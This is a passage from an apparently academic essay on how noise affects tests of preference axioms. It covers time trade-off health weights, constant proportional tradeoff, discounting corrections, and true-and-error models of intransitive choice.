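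The connection was much weaker at the individual level. After allowing for features of the lottery, a range £1 wider was associated with a change in valuation only about 11p larger. Width and those features together explained about 10% of the variation in the size of the changes. The effect was statistically significant, so ranges contain some information about noise, but they are a poor guide to how far a particular person's answer will move.

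Cubitt and colleagues discuss two explanations for the connection. A person may be aware that she would choose differently on different occasions, so her range is a forecast of her own noise. Or she may lack good reasons for choosing either way, much as someone who doesn't follow French politics may be unsure who the president is. In that case, she could still answer the same way every time, perhaps by always choosing the middle of her range. We can't distinguish these explanations from the experiment's data, because nobody asked the participants how much they expected their choices to vary.

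The researchers also tested whether people with wider ranges violated the rules of expected utility theory more often. One rule is that reducing the chances of winning in two gambles by the same factor should not change which gamble a person prefers. Many participants' valuations violated this rule, but people with wide ranges were mostly no more likely to violate it. Of 24 tests on this and a related rule, only two showed a significant connection at the 5% level, about one more than expected by chance. For a third rule, 35 of 39 people had at least one violation. Width was related to these violations in only one set of lotteries, where people with wider ranges had fewer of them.

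Earlier experiments by Butler and Loomes suggested that imprecision helps to explain violations like these. Cubitt and colleagues had around 40 people in each test, so they could have missed a modest effect, and they did not test constant proportional tradeoff. Still, their results do not support the idea that people who fail a test of an axiom are mostly unsure of their preferences.

#### Ranges for health states

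Researchers in Poland have since collected ranges for time trade-off answers from 184 students. Each student valued 13 health states in a face-to-face interview, with a duration of 10 years unless the state seemed worse than death. For the last ten states, the interviewer also asked for two ranges. The narrower range contained the answers that seemed as good as the one the student had given, and the wider range contained every answer the student wouldn't rule out. The researchers represented these judgments with *fuzzy sets*, in which a value can belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1. Values in the narrower range belonged fully, and membership declined to zero at the edges of the wider range.

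Only about 20% of the narrower ranges had zero width. When students refused to give up any time, their narrower range still included giving some up in 35% of cases. At least some people who refuse may therefore have no firm objection to trading, but in the 1997 experiment a refusal at both durations counts as a perfect pass.

The interviews also provide a check on noise that doesn't depend on any theory of preference. Some health states were worse than others in at least one respect and better in none, and it is hard to believe that anyone really prefers more pain with nothing in return. Across 3,114 such pairs, students valued the worse state more highly 129 times (4.1%), and these must be almost entirely errors. The narrower ranges overlapped in 65 of the 129 cases and the wider ranges in 83. In the other 46 cases, more than a third, even the wider ranges were too narrow to cover the error.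 Some of those failures have a technical cause, since a range couldn't extend from states better than death to states worse than death. The 129 cases also include only errors large enough to reverse the order of two states, and the ranges may cover smaller errors more often.

To find a student's value, the interviewer offered various numbers of healthy years, which the student turned down until one seemed right. In 56% of the valuations, the narrower range, within which students reported that they couldn't single out a best answer, included a number they had turned down minutes earlier. Here too, ranges and choices evidently don't measure the same thing, so an analyst can't simply use one to predict errors in the other.

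### Getting better bounds

Later experiments support Bleichrodt and Johannesson's call for compulsory ranges. In 1997, when ranges were optional, students stated them for at most 27% of the answers used in the individual test. In the later experiments, which asked directly about unsureness, students gave ranges for 80% or more of their answers. These experiments used lotteries rather than health states, and the Polish students had different instructions, but the contrast suggests that many students in 1997 marked a single value because it was easier. If so, the defence of 90% as a maximum is much weaker, because some of those students may have had real ranges wider than ±0.075.

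Compulsory ranges seem practical too. Only three of the Polish students said they found the ranges difficult to give, and the interviewers suspected difficulty in seven more. A precise person shouldn't have to invent a range, but a researcher can ask her to confirm that she is sure on both sides of her answer. The analyst would then know that a single value means she is precise.

If artificial intervals are still necessary, the researcher should fix their width before seeing the answers. In 1997 the width came from the median of the stated ranges, so everyone else passed more easily if the students who volunteered a range were less certain. Using one width for both health states is also questionable, because the Polish students were less precise about more severe states. And an interval centred on the stated value may be in the wrong place. Cubitt and colleagues found that people's single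 values differed significantly from the middle of their ranges for 11 of the 33 lotteries, usually falling below it.

A better way to choose the width is to decide what difference would matter. For a health agency comparing treatments, a difference of 0.05 in a weight amounts to half a healthy year over 10 years and a year and a half over 30. The agency might ignore the first but not the second. A study could report pass rates for several tolerances, so readers with different purposes can find the one they need.

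Any such study should also report how many people would pass with unrelated answers. The 44% above assumes a normal distribution, but researchers with the original data can estimate this share without that assumption. They can pair each person's range for 10 years with someone else's range for 30 years in the same health state, count the overlaps, and repeat this with many random pairings. The resulting pass rate is a minimum standard for the test, because an inconsistent person's own answers will usually be closer together than those of two strangers. If 90% of people pass with their own answers and 44% with a stranger's, the answers at least contain information about individuals, but if 85% pass with a stranger's, the 90% pass rate provides almost no evidence about the axiom.

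## Do departures from constant proportional tradeoff run in one direction?

If everyone satisfied constant proportional tradeoff and each person's answers differed only because of noise, weights would rise with duration about as often as they fall. This holds even if the noise is skewed, for instance because nobody can give a weight above 1, as long as it has the same distribution at both durations. (In tests that use choices, such as tests of transitivity, unequal error rates can upset this symmetry.) If weights mostly change in one direction, there must therefore be another explanation, and an obvious one is that people's preferences violate the axiom.

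In the 1997 experiment, weights fell with duration for 68 students and rose for 65. Suppose some students' weights really fall with duration and always show it, others' really rise and always show it, and noise sends the rest either way with equal probability. Then the difference between the counts, divided by the number of students, estimates the share whose weights really fall minus the share whose weights really rise. Here that is 3 out of 133, or about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −15% to 19%. The counts can't determine either share separately, because they fit a group in which no student's weights really change with duration as well as one in which half really rise and half really fall.

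Other experiments did find a drift. Attema and Brouwer reviewed sixteen earlier tests, including the one from 1997, and compared the average weights. Six tests found no difference between durations, six found lower weights for longer durations, one found higher weights, and three had mixed results. If the axiom were true, sixteen tests at the 5% level should produce about one false rejection, so chance is a poor explanation for these results, even though two of the six studies with falling weights reported no p-values. The direction is harder to interpret because the durations ranged from three months to 50 years and the health states from mild to very severe. In one study, a quarter of the patients refused to give up any time when they had less than a year to live but gave some up at longer durations.

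### What the discounting correction changes

People who value distant years less than near ones tend to give lower weights for longer durations. To allow for this, write the utility of T years in health state Q as W(Q) × V(T) again, with W equal to 1 for full health. If X healthy years are as good as T years in Q, then V(X) = W(Q) × V(T), and so

V(X) / V(T) = W(Q).

The ordinary axiom requires X/T to be the same for every duration, while *generalised* constant proportional tradeoff requires this of V(X)/V(T). A person satisfies the generalised version if she always gives up the same proportion of the utility of her remaining years, even if the proportion of years varies.

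The two conditions coincide if V(T) is a power of T. With V(T) = √T and W(Q) = 0.6, for example, a person gives 3.6 healthy years for 10 years in Q and 7.2 for 20, a weight of 0.36 both times. The conditions differ if a person discounts every year at the same rate. In Attema and Brouwer's example, the person with weights of 0.5 and 0.39 discounts at 10% and her W(Q) is always 0.62, so she satisfies the generalised axiom but not the ordinary one. For 30 years in Q she would give 9.0 healthy years, a weight of 0.30, and she would never give more than 9.7, however long the illness lasted.

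Constant-rate discounting can therefore make weights fall with duration, but not rise. If people discount this way and their uncorrected weights rise, the correction makes the violation larger.

To make the correction, a researcher has to know V. Attema and Brouwer measured it by having each respondent compare two lives over the same fixed period. In one, she is healthy for the first m years and ill for the rest. In the other, she is ill for the first m years and healthy for the rest. The researcher varies m until the respondent finds the two lives equally good. The years before m are then worth as much to her as the years after it, however severe the illness is. Repeating the question within each of the two parts of the period gives more points on the curve.

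*The effect of duration and time preference* gives the example of a respondent for whom the first 6 years of a 30-year period carry a quarter of its utility, the first 14 carry half, and the first 21 carry three-quarters. She judges 20 years in a health state equal to 7 healthy years, which gives an uncorrected weight of 0.35. Interpolation between her points shows that the first 7 years carry 0.281 of the total utility and the first 20 carry 0.714. Her corrected weight is therefore 0.281/0.714, or 0.39.

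A correction based on the wrong V can create a violation. In *Time preference bias in Time Trade Off*, van der Pol and Roux (2005) could not reject the axiom for uncorrected weights or for weights corrected with each person's own discount rate, but the axiom failed when they applied standard discount rates to everyone. According to Attema and Brouwer's review, the respondents were students and the durations were 20 and 50 years, which are long enough for the discount rate to matter a great deal. Someone who does not discount might consider 20 years in a health state equivalent to 12 healthy years, and 50 years equivalent to 30, a weight of 0.6 each time. An analyst who assumed a 5% discount rate would calculate weights of 0.71 and 0.85 from the same answers.

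### A drift in the unexpected direction

Attema and Brouwer also ran their own experiment, with 70 students in Rotterdam. They analysed the answers of 56, after excluding 14 who gave an inconsistent answer or misunderstood the discounting task. The students stated how many healthy years were as good as 14 years with back pain, and then as good as 27. In a second pair of questions, they stated how many years with back pain were as good as 10 healthy years, and as good as 22.

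| Fixed duration | Uncorrected mean weight | Corrected mean weight |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years with back pain | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 27 years with back pain | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 10 healthy years | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 22 healthy years | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Weights rose with duration in both pairs, and the increase was significant before and after the correction. Most earlier violations of constant proportional tradeoff were in the opposite direction, and discounting can't explain the increase.

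Response habits might explain some of it. In the first pair, 34% of the students gave a second answer exactly twice as large as the first. Since 27 is slightly less than twice 14, a student who answers 10 and then 20 has weights of 0.71 and 0.74. If these students had average weights, their doubling accounts for about 0.01 of the 0.04 rise. In the second pair, 23% gave the same answer twice. A student who says that 40 years with back pain are equal to 10 healthy years, and also to 22, has weights of 0.25 and 0.55. Her answers imply that 10 healthy years are as good as 22, which she surely doesn't believe.

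The rise remained significant when the researchers excluded these students, so it may be partly real. But the form of the question mattered much more than the duration. A weight of 0.71 means that 10 healthy years are as good as 14 years with back pain, and a weight of 0.37 means that they are as good as 27.

Attema and Brouwer suggested that weights might follow a U shape, high for short and long durations and lower in between. People with little time left may be reluctant to give up any of it, and people with a lot of time may refuse to give up more than a fixed number of years. No earlier study had covered a wide enough range of durations to check.

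### Ten durations instead of two

Attema and Brouwer (2011), in *Constantly Proving The Opposite*, tested the idea on 83 business students and analysed the answers of 76. Each student valued back pain at ten durations between 1 and 46 years, in random order. The researchers mostly avoided round numbers, to make simple percentages less tempting, and found each value through a series of choices instead of asking for it directly. These mean weights are derived from the distribution of answers that the article gives for each duration.

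| Years with back pain | Mean weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 0.79 |
| 19 | 0.80 |
| 26 | 0.76 |
| 31 | 0.81 |
| 39 | 0.72 |
| 46 | 0.76 |

The weights differ by more than chance would explain, but they follow neither a U nor a straight line. The axiom still failed after correction for discounting, although the corrected weights tended to rise with duration.

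If a study had used only two of these durations, its result would have depended on which two. The mean weight rises by 0.05 between 10 and 31 years, falls by 0.09 between 7 and 39 years, and doesn't change between 10 and 26 years. Attema and Brouwer could not reject the axiom when they looked only at 15, 19 and 26 years, and they suspect that some earlier studies supported it because those studies happened to use similar durations.

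The zigzag probably comes from round numbers. When the duration was 19 years, 30 of the 76 students settled on about 17 healthy years, a weight of 0.89. When it was 26 years, many were drawn towards 20, and 16 of them settled on about 19, a weight of 0.73. This noise doesn't average out, because many students shift towards the same round number. A larger sample would only make the difference more significant. So when mean weights differ between durations, we can rule out symmetric noise, but we can't yet conclude that anyone's preferences violate the axiom.

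### Answers that look proportional

A response habit can also hide a violation. For some very bad health states, people have a *maximal endurable time*, a duration beyond which they think living longer in that state would be worse. Someone who would rather live 25 years in a state than 50 can't satisfy constant proportional tradeoff for it. If she did, with some positive weight α, 25 years in the state would be as good to her as 25α healthy years, and 50 years as good as 50α. She would then have to prefer the 50 years, because more healthy years are better. So when she answers time trade-off questions, she should give fewer healthy years for 50 years in the state than for 25.

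Stalmeier, Bezembinder and Wakker (1997), in *Preference Reversals*, looked for women who preferred a shorter life in poor health to a longer one. The health state was metastasised breast cancer, with constant symptoms and a painless death from an unrelated accident. Of 48 university students, 34 preferred 25 years to 50, and 33 of them confirmed this at the end of the experiment. Yet 23 of the 33 judged 50 years with the cancer equivalent to more healthy years than 25 years with it. So did 14 of the 17 high-school students who preferred the shorter life.

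*Proportional Heuristics in Time Tradeoff and Conjoint Measurement* (Stalmeier, Bezembinder and Unic, 1996) had already reported mean weights for what appear to be the same 50 women, and for 21 others who preferred the longer life.

| Group | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 who preferred 25 years but gave more healthy years for 50 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
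| 13 who preferred 25 years and answered accordingly | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 21 who preferred 50 years | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The mean weight of the 37 women barely changes between 10 and 50 years. None of the 50 women satisfies the axiom for this health state, but a researcher who saw only the time trade-off answers would consider the 37 excellent evidence for it and the other 13 evidence against it. The 37 seem to have offered the same percentage whatever the question, a rule of thumb known as the *proportional heuristic*.

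Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because a large majority made the same error. When the researchers pointed out the contradiction to seven of the women, only one changed her answers, and not by enough to remove it. Fifty years with metastasised cancer is hard to imagine, though, so they ran another experiment with migraine on several days a week and durations of 10 and 20 years. Many students preferred the shorter life there too, and then usually gave more healthy years for the longer one.

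Dolan and Stalmeier argue that the heuristic casts doubt on time trade-off weights for states with a maximal endurable time. Their study again used durations of 10 and 20 years, and Attema and Brouwer's review lists it among the studies in which average weights fell as duration increased. We would expect this decrease if some respondents took their endurance limit into account. The average can fall even if many respondents follow a rule that keeps their own weights constant.

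A researcher can't use this contradiction to detect the heuristic for a milder state such as back pain, because people who want to live longer with back pain will give more healthy years as their answer for a longer duration whether or not they use the heuristic. We therefore don't know how many of the 1997 students used it. If most of them did, the even split between 68 and 65 isn't evidence for the axiom, because a student who repeats her percentage with some noise is as likely to drift up as down, whatever her preferences are.

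### Duration and discounting in recent studies

The most recent of these tests comes from *The effect of duration and time preference* (2023). A researcher interviewed 151 adults from a roughly representative UK sample by video about four health states lasting 10 and 20 years.

| Health state | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate problems in all five areas | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Severe mobility problems, milder problems elsewhere | 0.73 | 0.71 |
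| Severe mobility problems and severe unhappiness | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Severe problems with self-care and pain | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Only the last difference was significant. The questionnaire allowed weights as low as −1 for 10 years but only −0.5 for 20. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers applied the same lower limit to both durations. The respondents also valued the states on behalf of a 10-year-old child, and duration had no significant effect on those values.

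This study provides a rare check on the assumption that noise is similar at both durations. Giving a clearly worse state a higher weight is almost by definition an error, and respondents did so in 34 of 453 comparisons at 10 years and 33 of 453 at 20 years.

The average respondent did not discount future years, but individuals differed widely. Thirty-nine people discounted positively both for themselves and for the child, while 60 discounted negatively, valuing later years more than earlier ones. Such a mixture could produce the 1997 results even if no student satisfied the ordinary axiom. Suppose everyone has a corrected weight of 0.6, half the group discounts at 3% a year, and the other half at −3%. The first half's uncorrected weights fall from 0.56 at 10 years to 0.49 at 30, and the second half's rise from 0.64 to 0.70. The overall mean goes from 0.60 to 0.59, and equal numbers of people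 have rising and falling weights.

But I would not put much weight on the figure of 60, because the method compares a life that gets better with one that gets worse, and some people may simply like improvement. The study also included no repeated questions to check how stable the discounting answers were. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference*, used the same method with 150 people in the UK, a shorter period and a different illness, and most of them discounted positively. The researchers asked half the participants to imagine their lives in 10 and 20 years' time, hoping this would make them discount less. It made no significant difference, so analysts still have to correct the answers afterwards.

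Researchers don't agree on how to account for discounting. *Time trade-off*, a review of the method, explains that ignoring discounting makes weights too low, but that many researchers consider it difficult to measure. One solution is to ask time trade-off questions at two durations and solve for the discount rate and the weight that fit both answers. This may be useful for estimating weights, but it can't test the generalised axiom. With two answers and two unknowns, the analyst interprets any drift as discounting and would need a third duration to check the result.

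### From a mean to a share of people

A change in the mean weight sets a minimum for the share of people who violate the axiom, while a constant mean puts no limit on that share. If the mean changes by d and nobody's weight changes by more than M, at least d/M of the group must have weights that change. In Attema and Brouwer's first experiment, the mean rose by 0.04 between 14 and 27 years. If the whole rise reflected real preferences and no student's real weight changed by more than 0.20, at least a fifth of the students violated the ordinary axiom.

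The second condition is the difficult one, because doubling an answer or settling on a round number also moves the mean. The calculation also gives only a minimum, because the other four-fifths might satisfy the axiom, or their weights might drift in both directions and cancel out. A researcher would have to ask the same people the same questions more than once to tell these cases apart.

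## How does asking the same question twice reveal the share?

When people answer the same question differently within a short time, a true-and-error model treats the change as an error. It uses the frequency of these changes to estimate the share of people whose preferences really violate an axiom.

### From one question to three

Suppose a share p of respondents prefer gamble X to gamble Y, and the rest prefer Y. Each time respondents answer, they record the opposite of their preference with probability e. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, assumes that errors are independent, so for a given preference, the probability of each pair of answers is the product of the two answers' probabilities.

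| First and second answer | If she prefers X | If she prefers Y |
|---|---|---|
| X, X | (1 − e)² | e² |
| X, Y | e(1 − e) | e(1 − e) |
| Y, X | e(1 − e) | e(1 − e) |
| Y, Y | e² | (1 − e)² |

The two middle rows are the same in both columns. The rate of disagreement, d, therefore depends on the error rate but not on what anyone prefers:

d = 2e(1 − e), so e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

If 32% of people change their answer, the error rate e is 0.2. An error rate of 0.8 would also produce 32%, so the model assumes that e is below one half, meaning that people record their real preference more often than not.

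Once we know e, we can calculate p with the Rogan-Gladen formula, using s = 1 − e and q = e. If e is 0.20 and 62% of the answers are X, then p = (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 70%. We can also use the repeats to check the model, because switches from X to Y should be as common as switches from Y to X. If 20 people in 100 switch one way and only 5 switch the other way, random error can't fully explain the switches.

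Some axioms can be tested with two questions. For constant proportional tradeoff, a researcher could ask people to choose between 10 years with back pain and 6 healthy years, and then between 30 years with back pain and 18 healthy years. Someone who satisfies the axiom prefers the longer life both times or the healthy life both times. But with an error rate of 0.2 on each question, she will still give conflicting answers 32% of the time, exactly as often as she contradicts herself on a repeated question. Conflicts count against the axiom only if they are more common than that. If k is the share of people whose answers conflict and c the share whose preferences conflict, then

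k = d + c(1 − 2d).

With 32% disagreement and 41% conflict, c is 25%. This is a minimum for the share who violate the axiom. Someone with weights of 0.70 and 0.62 also violates it, but she prefers the longer life in both questions, so her answers don't conflict.

Transitivity takes three questions. If the error rate is the same for all of them, the earlier formulas apply. A transitive person shows a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is half the rate of disagreement, and a person who really holds a cycle looks transitive with probability 3e(1 − e), which is one and a half times that rate. If k is now the share of people who show a cycle and c the share who hold one, then

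k = c(1 − 3d/2) + (1 − c)d/2, so c = (k − d/2) / (1 − 2d).

Suppose 32% of repeated answers disagree and 19.6% of people show a cycle. Then c, the share of people who really hold one, is 0.036/0.36, or 10%. Among 1,000 people, we would expect 196 to show a cycle and 100 to really hold one.

| | Show a cycle | Look transitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really hold a cycle | 52 | 48 | 100 |
| Really transitive | 144 | 756 | 900 |
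| Total | 196 | 804 | 1,000 |

The apparent share of consistent respondents is 80.4%, but the true share is 90%. Nearly three-quarters of the people whose answers show a cycle answered that way by mistake, and nearly half of the people who really have a cycle give answers that don't show it.

The estimate is sensitive to the rate of disagreement. If that rate were 28% instead of 32%, the same 19.6% would imply that 13% of people hold a cycle. At 36% the share would be 6%, and at 39.2% it would be zero. A study therefore needs enough repeated questions to measure disagreement to within a few percentage points.

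### Why each question needs its own error rate

Choices among three options can form a cycle in either of two directions. When one direction was much more common than the other, researchers used to conclude that people's preferences were intransitive, because they assumed noise would favour neither direction. Birnbaum credits *Intransitive cycles* (Sopher and Gigliotti, 1993) with the objection that errors alone can produce such an imbalance.

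Suppose everyone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. They err 5% of the time on the first two questions but 30% of the time on the third, perhaps because A and C are hard to compare. A person who errs only on the third question chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. The probability of this is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30, or 27%. The opposite cycle requires errors on both easy questions and a correct answer on the hard one, which has probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.70, or 0.2%. One cycle is therefore about 150 times as common as the other, even though nobody's preferences are intransitive.

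Even with equal error rates, one cycle would be more common than the other here, because everyone has the same order of preference and that order is closer to one cycle. With an error rate of 13% on every question, the two cycles would occur about 10% and 1.5% of the time. Unequal rates make the imbalance much larger and make the simple formula for c inaccurate. Repeated answers would disagree 42% of the time on the hard question and 9.5% of the time on each easy one, an average of about 20%. An analyst who put that average into the formula would conclude that 29% of this population had cyclic preferences, although everyone's preferences are transitive.

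The full model therefore has a separate error rate for each question and eight shares, one for each possible pattern of preference over the three pairs. If respondents answer all three questions twice, there are 8 × 8 = 64 possible sets of answers. For a person with a given pattern, the probability of any set is a product of six factors, one for each answer. The factor is the question's error rate if the answer departs from the person's pattern, and one minus that rate if it matches. The predicted frequency of the set is this probability multiplied by the share of people with that pattern, summed over the eight patterns.

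A computer program then looks for the shares and error rates that bring the 64 predicted frequencies as close as possible to the observed ones. The analyst runs it again with the shares of both cycles fixed at zero and rejects transitivity if the fit is significantly worse. The analyst can also test whether the model fits at all, because the 64 frequencies contain 63 independent numbers and the model estimates only 10 parameters (three error rates and seven shares, since the eighth follows from the rest), which leaves 53 degrees of freedom.

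Most of the information about whether cycles are real comes from people who give the same cycle twice. In the worked example with 32% disagreement, a person who holds a cycle has a 26% chance of giving it both times, while a transitive person has less than a 2% chance of giving the same cycle twice. About 63% of people who repeat a cycle really hold one, compared with 27% of those who show a cycle in a single round.

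### A predicted cycle that mostly came from noise

*An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, by Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), looked for intransitive cycles that two theories of choice predict. Very few people repeated a cycle, and the data were compatible with transitive preferences.

In *Risky Decision Making*, Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016) looked for a cycle with a different cause by giving 100 people choices among gambles like these.

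| Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|
| Best | 90% chance of $96, 5% of $14, 5% of $12 |
| Middle | 90% chance of $96, 10% of $12 |
| Worst | 85% chance of $96, 5% of $90, 10% of $12 |

The best gamble is the middle one with a small improvement, and the worst is the middle one with a small reduction. Yet in earlier experiments around 70% of students chose the worst over the best, apparently because the way the prizes were split up misled them. The researchers wondered whether people would see which gamble was better in the two simpler comparisons, choosing best over middle and middle over worst, and still choose worst over best.

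Each block of questions included a second set of gambles with the same structure but slightly different amounts, which served as a repeat of the first. In the first block, 13 people showed the predicted cycle with one set and 17 with the other, but only 3 showed it with both. The model estimated error rates between 17% and 27%, and estimated that 8% of people had true preferences that followed the cycle (95% confidence interval 0% to 21%). By the last block, that estimated share was 0% (0% to 5%).

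Repeats across the whole experiment lead to the same conclusion. When people chose the better gamble in all three comparisons in one set, they did the same in the other set 74% of the time. When they gave the predicted cycle in the first set, they repeated it only 18% of the time.

Birnbaum and colleagues concluded that transitivity could be retained in both blocks, though the evidence is not quite as clear in the last block as in the first. Fixing both cycles at zero in the last block worsened the fit by 7.2, which is above the 5% threshold of 6.0 but below the 1% threshold of 9.2. The predicted cycle can't be responsible, because its estimated share was already zero. The opposite cycle, which nobody had predicted, had an estimated share of 3%.

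### Cycles that people repeated

Butler and Pogrebna's 2018 experiment produced many more cycles. They gave 100 people 11 triples of gambles, each gamble with three equally likely prizes. In one triple, X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. If each gamble has its own draw, X beats Y two times in three, Y beats Z two times in three, and Z beats X five times in nine. Someone who always chooses the gamble more likely to pay more therefore chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

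*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) could separate real cycles from errors because participants answered every question twice. Most of the real cycles ran in the opposite direction: Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. In the triple above, 26 people gave this opposite cycle both times, and the model estimated that 51% held it (95% confidence interval 40–62%). Two other triples also provided convincing evidence, with estimates of 34% (19–52%) and 38% (24–59%). The average over all 11 triples was 18%, counting only cycles in this direction.

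The estimates for the probable-winner cycle are much less reliable. For the triple above, its estimated share was 37%, with an interval from 0% to 52%. But nobody gave that cycle in the first round, so nobody can have repeated it, and fixing its share at zero hardly changed the model's fit. Only two triples contained significant evidence of this cycle, and in one of them, choosing the probable winner each time would have produced transitive choices.

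The triple with the most cycles also violated the model's assumptions. In the first round, 59 people gave the opposite cycle. In the second, 33 of them gave a different pattern, while only 13 other people switched to that cycle. Random errors should produce equal numbers of switches in each direction. Between the rounds, participants had ranked the three gambles in each triple. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so the task may have changed some people's preferences. That makes the 51% hard to interpret, but it doesn't account for the cycles in general, because the model fitted the other two triples well.

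Butler (2020) accepted in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* that the reanalysis largely agreed with the original findings and that the evidence for the opposite cycle was stronger. He explained that he and Pogrebna hadn't committed to a direction. Their gambles favoured the probable-winner cycle in one respect, but the gambles' average payouts were in the same order as in earlier experiments where the opposite cycle usually appeared.

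Butler disputed the importance of the result. Birnbaum had asked whether such violations were like friction in a physics laboratory, real but a distraction from the main principles. Butler answered that they are more like the voting paradox, in which a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. He said that paradox is also uncommon, but nobody considers it unimportant. He also argued that a person who wants the best chance of the higher prize would do worse by being transitive in these triples. That argument concerns whether people ought to satisfy the axiom. It doesn't affect the count, because someone with a good reason for her cycle still violates transitivity.

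### Sixty answers to each question

A group estimate of 18% could mean that 18% of people always hold a cycle, or that everyone holds one 18% of the time. To find out which, Birnbaum took the four triples in which Butler and Pogrebna had found the most cycles and asked 24 students each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 short sessions, all online and in under two hours. He set aside two students who gave the same answer to a repeated question only about half the time, the rate expected from pressing buttons at random. He then fitted the model separately to each remaining student, so that the eight shares became the proportions of time that student held each pattern.

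Seven of the 22 students held a cycle at least part of the time, by a test at the 1% level. Chance alone would produce this result for about one student in a hundred. One of the seven held the probable-winner cycle an estimated 95% of the time. Another gave that cycle almost every time in two of the triples and a transitive pattern almost every time in the other two. A third gave mostly transitive answers for about 20 sessions, then switched to the probable-winner cycle and gave it in every triple in each of the last eight sessions. At the other extreme, one student held a cycle an estimated 8% of the time, mostly in one triple towards the end.

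These results give three different answers to how many respondents are consistent. If a consistent respondent must never hold a cycle, the share is 68%, because 15 of the 22 students had no detectable cycle. If the pattern a student held most often only has to be transitive, the share is 91%, or 20 students. If we count patterns instead of people, 86% of the estimated true patterns were transitive. The first figure fits the definition of a consistent respondent best, but it is the hardest to establish, because failing to detect a cycle doesn't prove that a student never held one. It is also imprecise. With only 22 students, the 95% confidence interval for the share with a detectable cycle runs from about 16% to 53%.

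The study also shows why the repeated questions have to be asked close together. Students reversed 13.5% of their answers within a session and 18.1% between sessions. Treating all these reversals as noise gives error rates of about 7% and 10%, respectively. The higher rate would include real changes of preference, so an analyst using it could mistake some real cycles for errors.

### What the figure of 3% refers to

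Birnbaum's 2023 experiment with 220 students used the same four triples. He analysed another 40 students separately because they often contradicted themselves. Each student answered every question twice in each of two blocks, so there were 220 students × 4 triples × 2 blocks = 1,760 occasions on which someone answered all three questions in a triple twice. The model estimated that the true pattern was a cycle on 3% of these occasions, about 1% for the probable-winner cycle and 2% for its opposite.

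This figure differs from both the share of people who ever held a cycle and the share of answers that formed one. In a separate count of individuals, based on raw answers with no correction for error, a cycle was the most frequent pattern for eight students (3.6%), though only three of them gave it more than five times out of a possible 16. The share of students who occasionally held a cycle could be larger than either figure.

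Even 3% was more than errors could easily explain. If everyone had the same transitive preferences and a 10% error rate on each question, the probability of repeating a cycle within a block would be 0.66%. We would then expect one or two of the 220 students to do so for any given triple, and the probability of five or more doing so would be less than 2%. In at least six of the eight combinations of triple and block, significantly more students repeated a cycle than the transitive model predicted.

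The 40 students with low consistency had error rates of 37% to 39% but showed almost no sign of real cycles. Including them left the overall estimate at 3%. Unreliable answers evidently weren't associated with intransitive preferences in this sample.

#### Two error rates for one question

The usual model assumes that people who prefer X make errors as often as people who prefer Y. This could easily be false. For example, people who prefer a sure amount may prefer it strongly, while people who prefer the gamble may be nearly indifferent and so make more errors. The 2023 analysis therefore also used a version with two error rates for each question, one for each preference.

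If people who prefer A and people who prefer B can have different error rates, one question asked twice isn't enough to determine the true share. Suppose that 65 of 100 people choose A twice, 15 choose B twice, and 10 switch in each direction. With one error rate, e is 11% and 82% of people prefer A. With two error rates, any share from about 65% to 85% fits the data perfectly. At 65%, people who prefer A would have an error rate of 3% and people who prefer B an error rate of 35%. The range still excludes 100%, so we can reject the claim that everyone prefers A.

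With three questions, there are enough response patterns to estimate both error rates for each question. This model has six error rates, which leaves 50 degrees of freedom to test its fit. It fitted only slightly better than the simpler version, and its estimate for cycles was also 3%, so unequal errors of this kind don't explain the cycles.

#### Why the same gambles gave different results

On these four triples, the opposite cycle made up about 33% of preference patterns in the 2018 data, 5% in the study with 60 repetitions, and 2% in the study with 220 students. For the triple with an earlier estimate of 51%, the estimate fell to 2% when students answered 60 times.

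Part of the fall is a selection effect. Birnbaum chose the four triples because they had the highest rates in 2018, and results picked for being extreme usually become less so in a new sample. The experiments also differed. In 2018 each gamble had its own draw, while in the later studies one draw decided both gambles. The 2023 questionnaire also added questions in which the safer gamble was plainly better, and these may have discouraged people from following a fixed rule. Length is a less convincing explanation, because the 2018 experiment was also short and had the most cycles. Nobody has varied these features one at a time. A correction for noise gives the true share for a particular group and questionnaire, and another questionnaire could yield a different share.

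### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that errors are independent, which would be false if people repeated their first answer from memory. Suppose all respondents are transitive and have an error rate of 20%, but they copy a quarter of their second answers from memory. Disagreement between rounds falls from 32% to 24%, while 16% of people still show a cycle in each round. The simple formula then implies that 8% of them have cyclic preferences, though none do. To make copying harder, experimenters put other questions between the repeats and swap the positions of the two options, so a person has to press the opposite button to give the same answer.

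Someone can also make the same mistake every time, and the model would miss it because it counts only variation in a person's answers as error. In the study with 60 repetitions, the questionnaire included two choices in which one gamble was at least as good as the other whatever happened, and better in some cases. Five of the 22 students usually chose the worse gamble. Two of them did so on all 60 occasions, and their answers to the main questions agreed across repetitions 99% of the time. They seem to have followed a rule of always taking the gamble with the smaller spread of prizes, which made their answers transitive and very reliable. Like the women who offered a fixed percentage of their remaining years, they would pass a test of an axiom whether or not their considered preferences satisfied it.

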